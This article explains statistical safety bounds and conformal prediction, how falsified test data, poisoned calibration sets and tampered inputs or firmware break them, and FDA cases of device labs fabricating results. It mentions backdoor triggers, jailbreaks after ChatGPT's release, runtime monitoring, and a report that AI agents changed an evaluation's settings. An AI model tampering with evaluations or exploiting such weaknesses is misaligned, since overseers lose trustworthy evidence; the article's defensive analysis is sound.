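# Statistical safety guarantees that assume an uncompromised data and deployment pipeline

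## What a statistical safety guarantee says and what it takes for granted

A statistical safety guarantee is a bound on how often a system fails, derived from data and stated with a confidence level. A typical guarantee is that a device gives a wrong answer in at most 0.1% of cases, with 95% confidence. Makers of medical devices offer figures like this to regulators and buyers, and several groups of researchers now want AI developers to do the same. Well-established mathematics turns a count of failures in a test into a limit on the failure rate in use. But the limit holds only if the test records are true, the system in use receives real inputs, and the software in use is the software that passed the test.

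People can break each of these conditions on purpose. A laboratory can invent test results, an intruder can alter a scan before a diagnostic program reads it, and someone with access to a device's updates can replace the program itself. In each case, the stated bound stays the same but no longer describes the device. Many of the documented examples involve medical devices, because regulators publish recalls and warnings about them and security researchers have examined them for years.

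### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose a tester runs a device on n independent cases and counts k failures. For any true failure rate p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of seeing k or fewer failures. The Clopper–Pearson method, the standard exact procedure, sets the upper bound at the value of p for which this probability equals 1 − c, where c is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, any failure rate above the bound would produce k or fewer failures less than 5% of the time.

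With no failures at all the sum is short. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − c and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

If 3,000 independent cases produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. This is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, lists the number of failure-free trials needed for different targets: 29 for a failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each tenfold improvement requires about ten times as many trials, so testing alone cannot practically demonstrate the strictest targets. Critical aircraft functions, for example, may fail no more than once in a billion hours, a limit that *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) presents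 as a model for AI regulation. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure.

The 95% describes the method, not any one device. If many testers followed the procedure on many devices, at most one in twenty of their bounds would fall below the true failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the method to AI control policies and explains that it is attractive for safety work because its guarantee holds for every sample size, however small, and every true failure rate. The guarantee requires the trials to be independent and identically distributed, meaning that no outcome affects another and all of them come from the same source. *CORE-RL* meets this requirement by drawing a new starting state and new random noise for every run. The requirement is harder to meet in a hospital study, where 3,000 scans from 300 patients are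 not 3,000 independent cases. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers containing the true one with a chosen probability, needs only a weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that shuffling past and future cases together would not change their joint probabilities.

### What thirty bad records do to the bound

Now suppose the tester cannot trust 30 of the 3,000 recorded successes, perhaps because one clinic filled in forms for patients it never examined. If the device would have failed on all 30, the correct result is 30 failures in 3,000 cases, and the upper bound rises to about 1.4%. Correcting 1% of the records makes the bound more than thirteen times as high, and correcting fewer would also raise it.

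| Recorded successes that were really failures, out of 3,000 | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.56% |
| 30 | 1.35% |

The bound depends heavily on what the tester knows about the bad records. If she can identify the 30 and has good reason to think they went wrong for reasons unrelated to the device's performance, she can exclude them with little effect on the bound, since 2,970 clean cases still give 0.101%. The bound rises to 1.4% because she does not know how the device would have done on those cases and suspects that whoever falsified them was hiding failures. A larger study cannot bring this worst-case bound below 1% if 1% of the records are still bad. With 300,000 cases, of which 3,000 are suspect, it is still just over 1%.

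### Sensitivity and its confidence interval

Makers of diagnostic devices usually quote sensitivity and specificity rather than a failure rate. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats both figures as estimates in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The agency wants confidence intervals alongside them because another group of patients would probably give different numbers. The EQUATOR Network's *24. Estimates of accuracy*, an entry in a reporting checklist for such studies, states that a study never determines a test's true sensitivity.

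A missed case is a failure, so the binomial bound applies directly. If a device finds 285 of 300 cancers, its estimated sensitivity is 95% and the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 92%. If 15 of those detections were fabricated and the device in fact missed the cancers, the correct estimate is 90% and the lower bound about 87%. A doctor can't detect the fabrication from the label. The interval around the false figure is as narrow as it would be if all 285 detections were real, because its width depends on the number of patients and the recorded results, and the fabricated detections count toward both.

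The same FDA guidance distinguishes sampling uncertainty from bias. A confidence interval measures the uncertainty that comes from the choice of subjects, which shrinks as a study grows. Bias pushes an estimate systematically up or down, and simply adding subjects "will do nothing to reduce bias". The agency had honest errors in mind, including mistakes in the reference standard, which is the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. Fabricated results bias an estimate in the same sense, except that the person fabricating them chooses the direction.

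### Three conditions

A bound obtained in a test carries over to use under three conditions:

1. The test data are honest.
2. The live inputs are genuine.
3. The deployed software is identical to the tested software.

Honest test data consists of real cases with outcomes recorded as they occurred. The cases must also be held out, meaning kept out of training and used only to measure performance. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA tells manufacturers that its reviewers need to know whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example because they come from entirely different clinical sites, and whether the model's developers had no access to them. Such separation guards against leakage, in which a model does well because the test cases influenced its development in some form. Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of data used to train, calibrate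 or test a model. Separation offers much less protection against it, because a clinic that has no contact with the developers can still falsify its records.

Research on AI agents relies on a condition similar to the one on live inputs. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study audits in which an evaluator starts an agent at several prepared points along a dangerous task, sees it fail every time, and infers that it is unlikely to complete the task after release. The number of attempts this inference covers depends on what happens after a failure in deployment. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, ten failures at each of four stages support a completion risk of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence, over as many as 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results cover only 10 attempts. Both figures also require what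 the researchers call the transport assumption, that success rates measured from the prepared points cap the success rates in every situation that arises in deployment. They state that the audit does not test this assumption. For a medical device, the equivalent assumption is that live scans and readings resemble the tested ones and really come from the patient. Input tampering, the deliberate alteration of what a deployed system receives from its sensors or network, violates this assumption without any change to the device itself.

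For software, Srivastava argues that evidence covers only the configuration tested, and proposes a register that ties each test result to the exact model, data, permissions and settings that produced it. A major change to a critical component then invalidates the result. The register is a sensible way to keep records, but Srivastava acknowledges that it has not yet been validated in practice. It also relies on someone reporting the change, and an attacker who replaces a device's firmware, the built-in software that runs it, won't do that. Attackers could make unreported changes anywhere in the deployment pipeline, which is everything between the tested system and its use: storage, updates, network, hardware and sensors.

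### Ordinary change and adversaries

All three conditions can also stop holding without anyone intending it. Hospitals buy new scanners, patient populations age, and a routine update introduces a bug. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that predict the consequences of their actions. To attribute failures to the right cause, it distinguishes deliberate manipulation of data or observations from failures that arise without an attacker, such as those caused by incomplete data. The distinction also affects how badly a statistical guarantee can fail.

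A failure rate is an average over cases. Suppose a device fails only on one unusual kind of scan, which makes up 0.1% of a hospital's scans. Its failure rate is 0.1%. If the patient population shifts and these scans become twice as common, the failure rate doubles to 0.2%, and a hospital that keeps records might notice the trend and measure again. But an adversary who knows about the weakness and controls the device's inputs can supply the unusual scan every time, so the failure rate on the cases he cares about is 100%. The device hasn't changed and the original measurement was correct, but it measured how often the device fails when nobody is choosing inputs to make it fail.

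In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2001) compares writing a reliable program, which has to withstand random errors, to programming Murphy's computer. A secure program has to withstand an intelligent opponent who repeatedly tries to make things go wrong at the worst possible time, so he compares writing one to programming Satan's computer, a phrase he takes from Anderson and Roger Needham.

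Random testing is also a poor way to find the weakness beforehand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. Worst-case analysis can tell the two apart. An attacker also looks for the worst case and has no reason to sample at random.

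The frequency of attacks also behaves differently from the frequency of component faults. Srivastava points out that the probability of attempted misuse changes in response to the system and its safeguards, so test results on misuse hold only for the level of effort and the version tested. A manufacturer can infer fairly little about the eleventh year from ten years without an attack if someone has published a flaw in the meantime. This is one reason device regulators treat the likelihood of an attack differently from the likelihood of a random fault.

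### Adding the chance of compromise

A simple decomposition puts the guarantee and the conditions side by side. It comes from a paper on catastrophic risks such as those that some people feared from particle colliders. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it really gives the chance of catastrophe on the supposition that the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

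P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, an argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. They considered mistakes in theories, models and calculations, and excluded deliberate fraud in a footnote.

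Nothing in the formula requires that restriction. Let X be a failure that does harm, and let A be the event that all three conditions hold. When they hold, the chance of harm is at most the guaranteed rate. When one of them fails, it could be anything up to certainty. Since no probability exceeds 1, it follows that:

chance of harm ≤ guaranteed rate + chance of compromise

With a guaranteed rate of 0.1% and a 1% chance of compromise, the limit is 1.1%, ten elevenths of which comes from the possibility of compromise. If the manufacturer runs ten times as many tests, 30,000 cases without a failure, the guaranteed rate falls to 0.01% but the limit falls only to 1.01%. Testing measures only the guaranteed rate. The chance of compromise has to be estimated in other ways, such as through audits of laboratories, security reviews or judgement, and the estimate does not carry a confidence level the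 way a binomial bound does.

The 1.1% limit counts every compromise as certain harm, so it holds regardless of what an intruder does. It also holds whether or not the test results and the attack are independent of each other. The actual rate may be much lower, because an intruder may do nothing or interfere only now and then. If a compromised device fails one time in ten, the figures above give a total of about 0.2%. That is still double the guaranteed rate, and the one-in-ten figure is itself a guess about what an unknown person will do.

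The chance of compromise is at most the sum of the chances that each of the three conditions fails. This follows a general rule in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety arguments, that doubt about a claim is no greater than the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to a fragment of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. They suspected that such levels would be very hard to reach. Medical uses can require even higher confidence. If a manufacturer has shown a guaranteed rate of 0.1% and wants to keep the total chance of harm below 0.2%, 0.1% is left for all three conditions, which requires about 99.97% confidence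 in each if it is split evenly.

An average can also hide whether harms occur separately or all at once. A 1% chance of compromise might mean that attackers reach one device in a hundred, or that there is a one in a hundred chance of a bad update reaching every device at once. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate the effect of a shared cause with an agent that must pass two steps in two attempts and succeeds at each with probability r. If the attempts are independent, it completes both steps with probability r², which is one in ten thousand when r = 1%. If a single hidden condition determines both outcomes, it completes both with probability r, or one in a hundred. A compromised update is one such hidden condition. Srivastava therefore asks for at least one severe scenario, such as the failure of a shared component, alongside any expected loss for systems that act at scale.

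Some proposals for AI certification are explicit about which part of the risk they cover. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability and a statistical tool to then compute an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. Their certificate covers errors that originate in the model itself. They do not claim to measure the risk from cyberattacks or coordinated adversaries, and they model failures as random events, following aviation practice. In terms of the decomposition, they offer a guaranteed rate and leave the chance of compromise to others. This division of labour is defensible as long as someone does address that chance.

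### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, makes an ambitious call for quantitative guarantees in AI. It argues that safety-critical AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and that above some level of risk the developer should carry the burden of proof. The proposed scheme has three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally by a formal proof, or else by a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

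Dalrymple and colleagues do not think testing alone can deliver this. In their simplest example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, so its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (If failures occur at random, binomial reasoning gives about 63% confidence in that figure, and the 95% bound is three per million.) But if other drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the conclusion may no longer hold. Deliberate attacks are also a concern. A developer or intruder could plant a hidden trigger, which causes behaviour that appears only on inputs they chose, in a form that is cryptographically hard for a tester to detect. And where people actively try to break a system, they may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found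 ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

A formal guarantee would be stronger, but as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, it is also conditional. It holds relative to a world model whose assumptions may be true only part of the time. In a simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they calculate that a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error of 0.1% per step, that is about 90% over a hundred steps and 37% over a thousand. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. This seems right, since explicit assumptions are easier to check, but someone still has to check them.

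The proposal includes several remedies for tampering. One is to build systems from simple sensors, memory and processors, each with a proof that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal tampering, because attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Another is to monitor the system as it runs and hand control to a trustworthy backup if there are signs that the world model is wrong. The backup is needed because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't safely be switched off. Monitoring would let operators check the guarantee's conditions during use instead of assuming they still hold after the test, but a monitor that reads the same falsified inputs as the device has nothing to compare them with.

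How much of the pipeline the guarantee covers depends on what the world model includes, and the paper's sketches differ on this. In the sketch on translating computer code, the world model includes what an attacker can and cannot do. In the sketch on managing a data centre, it includes cryptographically secured hardware, so the hardware's security is a premise of the guarantee. In the sketch of a medical diagnosis system, it covers the human body and environmental factors. That system reads doctors' notes and medical images, but the sketch does not model how these reach it. The sketch is only a few lines long, and a full design would presumably include this. Without it, a proof relative to that world model would not cover a scan that someone had altered between the scanner and the system.

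## Device test results fabricated by outside laboratories

The fullest public record of corrupted test evidence concerns alleged fraud by Chinese laboratories that test medical devices for manufacturers, rather than computer intrusion. The FDA has concluded that three laboratories copied results from other studies or created data that were "falsified or otherwise invalid", and it rejects all study data from them until they resolve the problem. The FDA's wording covers carelessness as well as deceit, but a statistical bound computed from such data is unreliable either way.

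Few manufacturers can do all their own testing. Lenz and Mullen (2024) explain in *Bad Labs! Bad Labs?*, a commentary on a law firm's blog, that device firms of every size struggle to maintain the facilities and specialists that an FDA submission requires. Most of the disputed results come from biocompatibility tests, which examine whether a device's materials harm living tissue. In a cytotoxicity test, technicians expose cells to an extract of the material and measure how many survive. In a sensitisation test, they look for allergic skin reactions in guinea pigs. In other tests, they check mice for signs of poisoning or examine rabbit muscle around an implanted sample. These tests usually produce a pass or a fail rather than a failure rate, but the FDA still uses them to infer from a sample how the device will behave in patients.

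### From a general warning to named laboratories

The FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), a letter to the device industry dated 20 February, warned that a growing number of outside laboratories were generating data that were "fabricated, duplicated from other device submissions, or otherwise unreliable". It mentioned numerous facilities in China and India but named none. Six days later, FDA investigators began inspecting Mid-Link Testing Company in Tianjin, and in March they inspected the Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute of Soochow University in Suzhou, which trades as SDWH. Both firms received warning letters in September.

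According to the FDA's *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), the firm's records from several studies showed multiple animals gaining exactly 0.5 grams between weighings. The firm's president and one of its study directors agreed that this was impossible. The study director said that when technicians could not get a stable reading from the scale, they added a number to the previous day's weight. Mid-Link's own investigation reached the same conclusion. Nobody supervising the study had noticed the pattern, and the invented weights went into the final report.

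SDWH discovered duplicated data in its own cytotoxicity reports. In *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024), the FDA objected that the firm had retrained the staff who edited the reports, but not the study directors and quality auditors who had signed them, and that it had not amended the reports by 13 March 2024. The FDA could not establish whether SDWH had told its clients. Inspectors also found that technicians measured six samples in each group and reported only five. If they dropped the worst reading each time, the reported average would be too favourable and the spread too small, so a confidence interval around the average would be misplaced and too narrow.

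Both firms replied that they had revised their procedures, retrained staff and repeated some tests. The FDA judged the replies inadequate because they gave no assurance that staff would follow the new procedures, and because SDWH still had not explained the duplication.

The FDA found further evidence of copying by analysing the test reports themselves. It put its findings to Mid-Link in December 2024 and set out its conclusions in a letter of 26 February 2025. Cytotoxicity results were identical or nearly identical in studies from different dates, and different groups of guinea pigs had identical sets of starting weights. A pig study of a device that reinforces surgical staple lines contained implausible bleeding assessments and weight gains. Mid-Link promised a comprehensive investigation, with an independent third party to verify the results, and asked for a meeting. The FDA replied that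 Mid-Link had not fully answered any of its five requests, which included explaining the anomalies and saying whether other studies had them too. It declined the meeting and announced that it would reject all data from all studies conducted at the firm.

SDWH received a similar letter in May 2025. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that the FDA again based its findings on implausible guinea pig weights, and that the agency was still reviewing two further replies from SDWH when it sent the letter. The FDA then issued a press release naming both laboratories and confirming that it would reject their data.

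The FDA cannot tell which of Mid-Link's studies are genuine, so it rejects them all and treats them as missing. This is harsh on manufacturers whose devices Mid-Link really did test, because they lose their evidence too.

When it issued the first warning letters, the FDA acknowledged that some affected devices might already be on the market and said it was assessing the effect on past submissions. Lenz and Mullen report that it has rescinded at least one 510(k) clearance over allegedly unreliable data. This type of clearance authorises a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer, Nautilus Gloves, attributed the discrepancies to a simple mistake. Lenz and Mullen, whose law firm petitioned the FDA on Nautilus's behalf, consider the legal basis questionable because the agency's express power to withdraw a clearance concerns unreliable clinical data, and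 these laboratories do non-clinical work.

### Two more laboratories

In January 2025, FDA investigators inspected CCIC Huatongwei, another laboratory in Suzhou. The FDA's warning letter, *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025), sent in June, describes nine sensitisation studies under four study directors that used the same six photocopied pages of source data. The pages covered everything from preparing the animals to the results, and included the technicians' signatures. Study directors also wrote final reports from templates that already contained observations, results and conclusions.

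The FDA had announced this inspection on 27 December 2024. Its investigators found that someone had modified every study folder on the archivist's portable drive on or about 5 January, the day before they arrived. Staff said they had been adding documents they had failed to archive.

After a further exchange of letters, the FDA (2026) announced on 12 June that it would reject all of CCIC Huatongwei's data too. The laboratory had offered a different explanation for almost every anomaly. It attributed identical tissue scores in several studies to a pathologist who had since resigned, and to an international standard that left scoring open to interpretation. The FDA answered that the study director had also signed the records, and that a loosely worded standard would not produce identical scores. Staff admitted photocopying record forms they had already signed and dated, "to improve operational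 efficiency", but said that technicians filled in the observations afterwards. But the copies also had identical handwritten slashes in the abnormal symptoms column, which would not have been on a blank form.

A fourth laboratory, Jiangsu Kerbio, received a warning letter in July 2025. According to the FDA's *Jiangsu Kerbio Medical Technology Group Co* (2025), one employee had apparently shaved three rabbits for one study and weighed three for another, both at 17:19 on the same day. An investigator also watched an employee retroactively fill in up to 26 days of observations and weights. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that Kerbio voluntarily suspended all FDA-related testing for three years. As of July 2026, the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, a list of laboratories whose data the agency rejects, included Mid-Link, SDWH and CCIC Huatongwei, but not Kerbio.

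### Why a confidence interval cannot reveal copying

Suppose a laboratory tests an extract of one device on ten animals, sees no reaction, and puts the same ten results in the file for a second device. By the binomial formula, ten tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and a reader of the two files would compute that bound for both devices. But the laboratory never tested the second device, so the data place no limit on its failure rate. Copying can also make a study look larger than it was. If the laboratory repeats the ten results to fill a table of 100 animals, the computed bound falls to about 3%.

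The formula treats copied cases the same as real ones. Interference can also come from sources other than a dishonest laboratory. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 some of its AI agents changed the settings of an evaluation.

In seven implantation studies at CCIC Huatongwei, 84 rabbits had surgery to implant material at 560 sites, and staff recorded no tissue reaction, bleeding or other abnormality in any of them. A statistician could treat the 84 animals as a single sample and calculate an upper bound of 3.5% on the share of rabbits that react. But the FDA considered the record highly improbable, because such invasive surgery should have produced at least some findings. The laboratory said that its technicians wrote "normal" when they judged a symptom unrelated to the material. That may explain some of the entries, but it also means that the record of no abnormalities did not describe what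 happened to the animals.

### The checks that worked

Comparing reports from different studies exposed the copying. A single matching value is weak evidence of copying. CCIC Huatongwei said its guinea pigs weighed between 300.0 and 330.0 grams at the start, which allows 301 readings to a tenth of a gram. If all were equally likely, a thousand animals would produce about 1,700 matching pairs by chance. But the probability that ten animals in one study would match ten in another in the same order would be about 1 in 6 × 10^24. Real weights cluster, which makes matches more likely, but even with only 30 equally likely readings the probability would be about 1 in 590 trillion.

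This also answers the laboratory's main defence, that animals selected within a narrow weight range and raised in the same conditions end up with similar weights. That would explain similar weights, but not long runs of identical ones. The FDA found matching pairs of weights from before and after treatment, in some cases with the same animal identification number. The laboratory also suggested that poor animal welfare might be responsible, but the agency replied that poor care would probably make weights vary more.

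The FDA also compared the figures with normal biology. CCIC Huatongwei reported average weight gains of 64.0 to 64.7 grams in its guinea pig studies, roughly 36% to 68% less than two animal suppliers' published growth curves would predict. The FDA concluded that the laboratory had either neglected the animals or reported false weights. It did not need to decide which, since unhealthy animals are unsuitable for the test. In another study, the laboratory admitted that its report did not match the raw data and supplied corrected figures, but the mice's corrected weight gains were still abnormally regular.

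These checks are good at catching crude fabrication. Lenz and Mullen point out that someone intent on deceiving may produce realistic figures that are nearly impossible to detect. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how many laboratories invent data more carefully, and a report that passes every plausibility test could still be false.

### Verification by manufacturers and accreditation

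The FDA holds manufacturers responsible for the data they submit. In a February 2024 letter, it told them to vet outside laboratories and independently verify all results. It acknowledged that manufacturers may struggle to recognise data copied from an unrelated submission, but expected them to notice results that are "improbable or impossible on their face".

Lenz and Mullen object that firms hire laboratories because they lack the expertise to do the testing, and that paying a second expert to review the first would add considerably to their costs. Lenz (2025), in *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns*, adds that a firm cannot know whether its report duplicates one the laboratory gave another client. The objection is strongest for copied data, because manufacturers do not see their competitors' submissions, as the FDA does. It is weaker for improbable values,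 because anyone can sort a column of weight gains and see that many are exactly 0.5 grams, or compare guinea pig weights with the growth curves that suppliers publish. A manufacturer could also ask for the original records or visit during a test, which might have exposed the photocopied pages at CCIC Huatongwei or the missing entries at Kerbio.

Accreditation offers limited protection against fabricated data. The FDA encourages manufacturers to use laboratories in its voluntary Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment, of which the law firm Knobbe Martens counted 113 in 2025. But the agency warns that using one does not replace an independent assessment of the data. An accreditor can establish that a laboratory has suitable equipment and procedures, but not that staff follow those procedures on every study. At Kerbio, the final reports of 63 studies carried a signed statement that the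 laboratory's internal quality unit had audited the protocol, raw data and report, but the FDA found a record of a raw-data audit for only three.

The reliability of outside verification also depends on who provides it. To defend its results, CCIC Huatongwei submitted reports by SDWH on animal health and housing conditions. The FDA was already rejecting SDWH's study data and did not consider these reports reliable either.

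The industry also complained that the February 2024 letter gave it nothing to act on. Lenz and Mullen argued that without names or details of the fraud, manufacturers could not avoid the bad laboratories, and honest laboratories in China and India fell under suspicion. They assumed the FDA was withholding names because of continuing investigations, and asked it to publish practical guidance and give deceived manufacturers the benefit of the doubt. The complaint was fair at the time, but the FDA has since answered much of it. It has named the laboratories, and its 2026 letter to CCIC Huatongwei describes the suspicious patterns over 51 pages, in enough detail for manufacturers to look for them in their own reports.

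The FDA blacks out the study numbers in the letters it publishes, so a manufacturer cannot use the letters to tell whether the FDA examined its own study. The process is also slow. The FDA decided to reject CCIC Huatongwei's data almost seventeen months after inspecting the firm, and the first public warning came about five months after the inspection. A manufacturer that hired the laboratory before that warning could have checked the FDA's list and found nothing against it.

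## Conformal prediction when calibration data or live inputs are manipulated

The laboratories' false records misled the people who read them. In some AI systems, false records would also change the system's answers, because test cases determine how cautious those answers are. Conformal prediction uses a group of held-out cases, the calibration set, to determine how large its sets of answers are. A system that reads chest X-rays might return "pneumonia" for one patient and "pneumonia or heart failure" for the next, with a guarantee that at least 90% of its sets contain the true diagnosis. The share of sets that contain the true diagnosis is called the coverage.

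### How split conformal prediction works

Machine learning researchers mostly use the split version, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data and keep the rest as the calibration set.
2. Score each calibration case by how badly the model's output fits the true answer. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
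3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer and return all those at or below the threshold.

With 999 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the rank is 0.9 × 1,000, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The system then returns every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for a blood clot and 5% for a tumour, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

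The coverage theorem states that if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then:

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds for any model and any number of calibration cases, though a bad model needs larger prediction sets to reach 90% coverage. It depends on the exact choice of rank. Developers often tune a threshold on held-out data already, but *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) points out that ordinary tuning gives no such guarantee about future cases.

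The proof ranks the new patient's score for the true diagnosis among the 999 calibration scores. Because the 1,000 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, ignoring ties. It is at or below the 900th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 900 or lower, which has probability 900/1,000. The proof uses exchangeability only to show that all ranks are equally likely, but without it the rank could have any distribution.

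The 90% is an average over patients and over possible calibration sets. If the cases are independent, the coverage from one set of 999 will usually be between about 88% and 92%. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients. A system with 95% coverage for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest still averages 90%.

### Fifty false scores out of 999

Suppose an attacker may have replaced up to 50 of the 999 scores, and nobody knows which. The system still sets its threshold at the 900th smallest score on the altered list. At least 900 scores are at or below the threshold and at most 50 of those are false, so at least 850 are genuine. The threshold is therefore no lower than the 850th smallest score on the original list. A new patient's score is at or below that 850th score with probability 850/1,000, so the guaranteed coverage falls to 85%.

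This worst case occurs when the attacker replaces the 50 highest scores with very low false ones, because the 900th score on the altered list is then the 850th on the original. Coverage cannot fall further, however much the attacker knows about the model, because the argument depends only on the number of scores replaced.

Using the 950th smallest score as the threshold restores the 90% guarantee, because at least 950 scores are then at or below the threshold and at least 900 of them are genuine. However, the answer sets become larger. In the X-ray example, the threshold might rise from 0.85 to 0.93, so that the set includes any diagnosis with a probability of at least 7%, and the same patient's set grows from two diagnoses to three. If nobody tampered with the data, coverage is 95%, and the system is more cautious than it needed to be.

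| Scores that may be false, out of 999 | Guaranteed coverage with the 900th score | Score that guarantees 90% | Coverage with that score if none are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 900th | 90% |
| 10 | 89% | 910th | 91% |
| 50 | 85% | 950th | 95% |
| 99 | 80.1% | 999th | 99.9% |
| 100 | 80% | none | – |

With 100 suspect scores, no higher score is left to use, and the system can guarantee 90% coverage only by returning every possible answer. One dishonest laboratory that supplied a fifth of the cases would be enough to cause this. If the manufacturer knows which cases came from that laboratory, it can drop them, much as the FDA does, and calibrate on the remaining 800 or so, provided these still resemble future patients.

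Conformal prediction appears to tolerate false records better than the binomial bound does, mostly because its target here is lax. When 1% of the records were false, the binomial bound on the failure rate rose from 0.1% to about 1.4%, whereas the same share of false scores raises the permitted error rate here only from 10% to 11%. A system with 999 calibration cases and a target of 99.9% must use the highest score. A single false score can double its error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the system cannot compensate by moving to a higher score because there is none.

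### Certified protection for the calibration set

The rank count covers an attacker who can replace a score with any value. Some defences keep the prediction sets smaller by assuming more about the attacker. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) assumes that an attacker has changed at most k calibration cases, by giving them wrong labels or by altering the images within a fixed distance. Its method uses the most cautious threshold given by any original data set that could have led to the one received.

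They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One maliciously chosen wrong label reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two reduced it to 85.9%. The certified version kept coverage at about 90% in both cases. On clean data, its average set grew modestly, from 1.41 labels to 1.58 and 1.62.

The prediction sets were much larger when the method had to allow for stronger attackers. They contained 3.2 labels on average when the attacker could make small alterations to every calibration image, and 7.3 when the alterations could be about twice as large. A set of 7.3 labels gives the user very little information.

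Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, want a guarantee for individual cases, because average coverage can stay at 90% while a particular patient's set loses the correct diagnosis. They divide the calibration data into groups, so that a false record affects only one group, then form an answer set from each group and keep only the answers that enough of the sets contain. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 calibration images in 22 groups, they proved for more than 93% of test images that an attacker who poisoned up to four calibration images could not remove any answer from the final set.

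For 90% coverage, the formula keeps an answer if at least 18 of the 22 sets contain it. Even an answer in all 22 sets therefore survives the corruption of at most four groups, and an attacker who corrupts five could remove it. The method tolerates more poisoning from attackers who add answers to make the sets uselessly large. With 15 poisoned cases, more than 87% of the sets provably gained no answers.

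### Dishonest participants in shared calibration

Hospitals often cannot pool patient records. In federated calibration, each hospital scores its own patients and sends a summary of the scores to a central server, which combines the summaries into one threshold. The server has no access to the records, so it cannot check the scores against them.

*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) simulated this arrangement with five data sets, two of them from healthcare. One contains recordings from the Sleep Heart Health Study, which the model sorts into six sleep stages, and the other contains pathology images, which it sorts into nine tissue types. With 40% of the participants dishonest and a coverage target of 90%, coverage fell to 83.5% on the sleep data and 83.7% on the pathology images. A different kind of false report raised coverage to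 100%, but every prediction set then contained all the possible sleep stages or tissue types and so gave no information.

Counting ranks gives almost the same figures. Suppose 400 of 1,000 reported scores are false and all lie below the threshold. The 900th smallest score is then the 500th smallest of the 600 genuine ones, which gives 500/600, or 83.3%. In the earlier example, the attacker could choose which scores to replace, and 400 replacements would have reduced the guarantee to about 50%. A dishonest hospital does less damage because it can falsify only its own patients' scores, which include both low and high ones.

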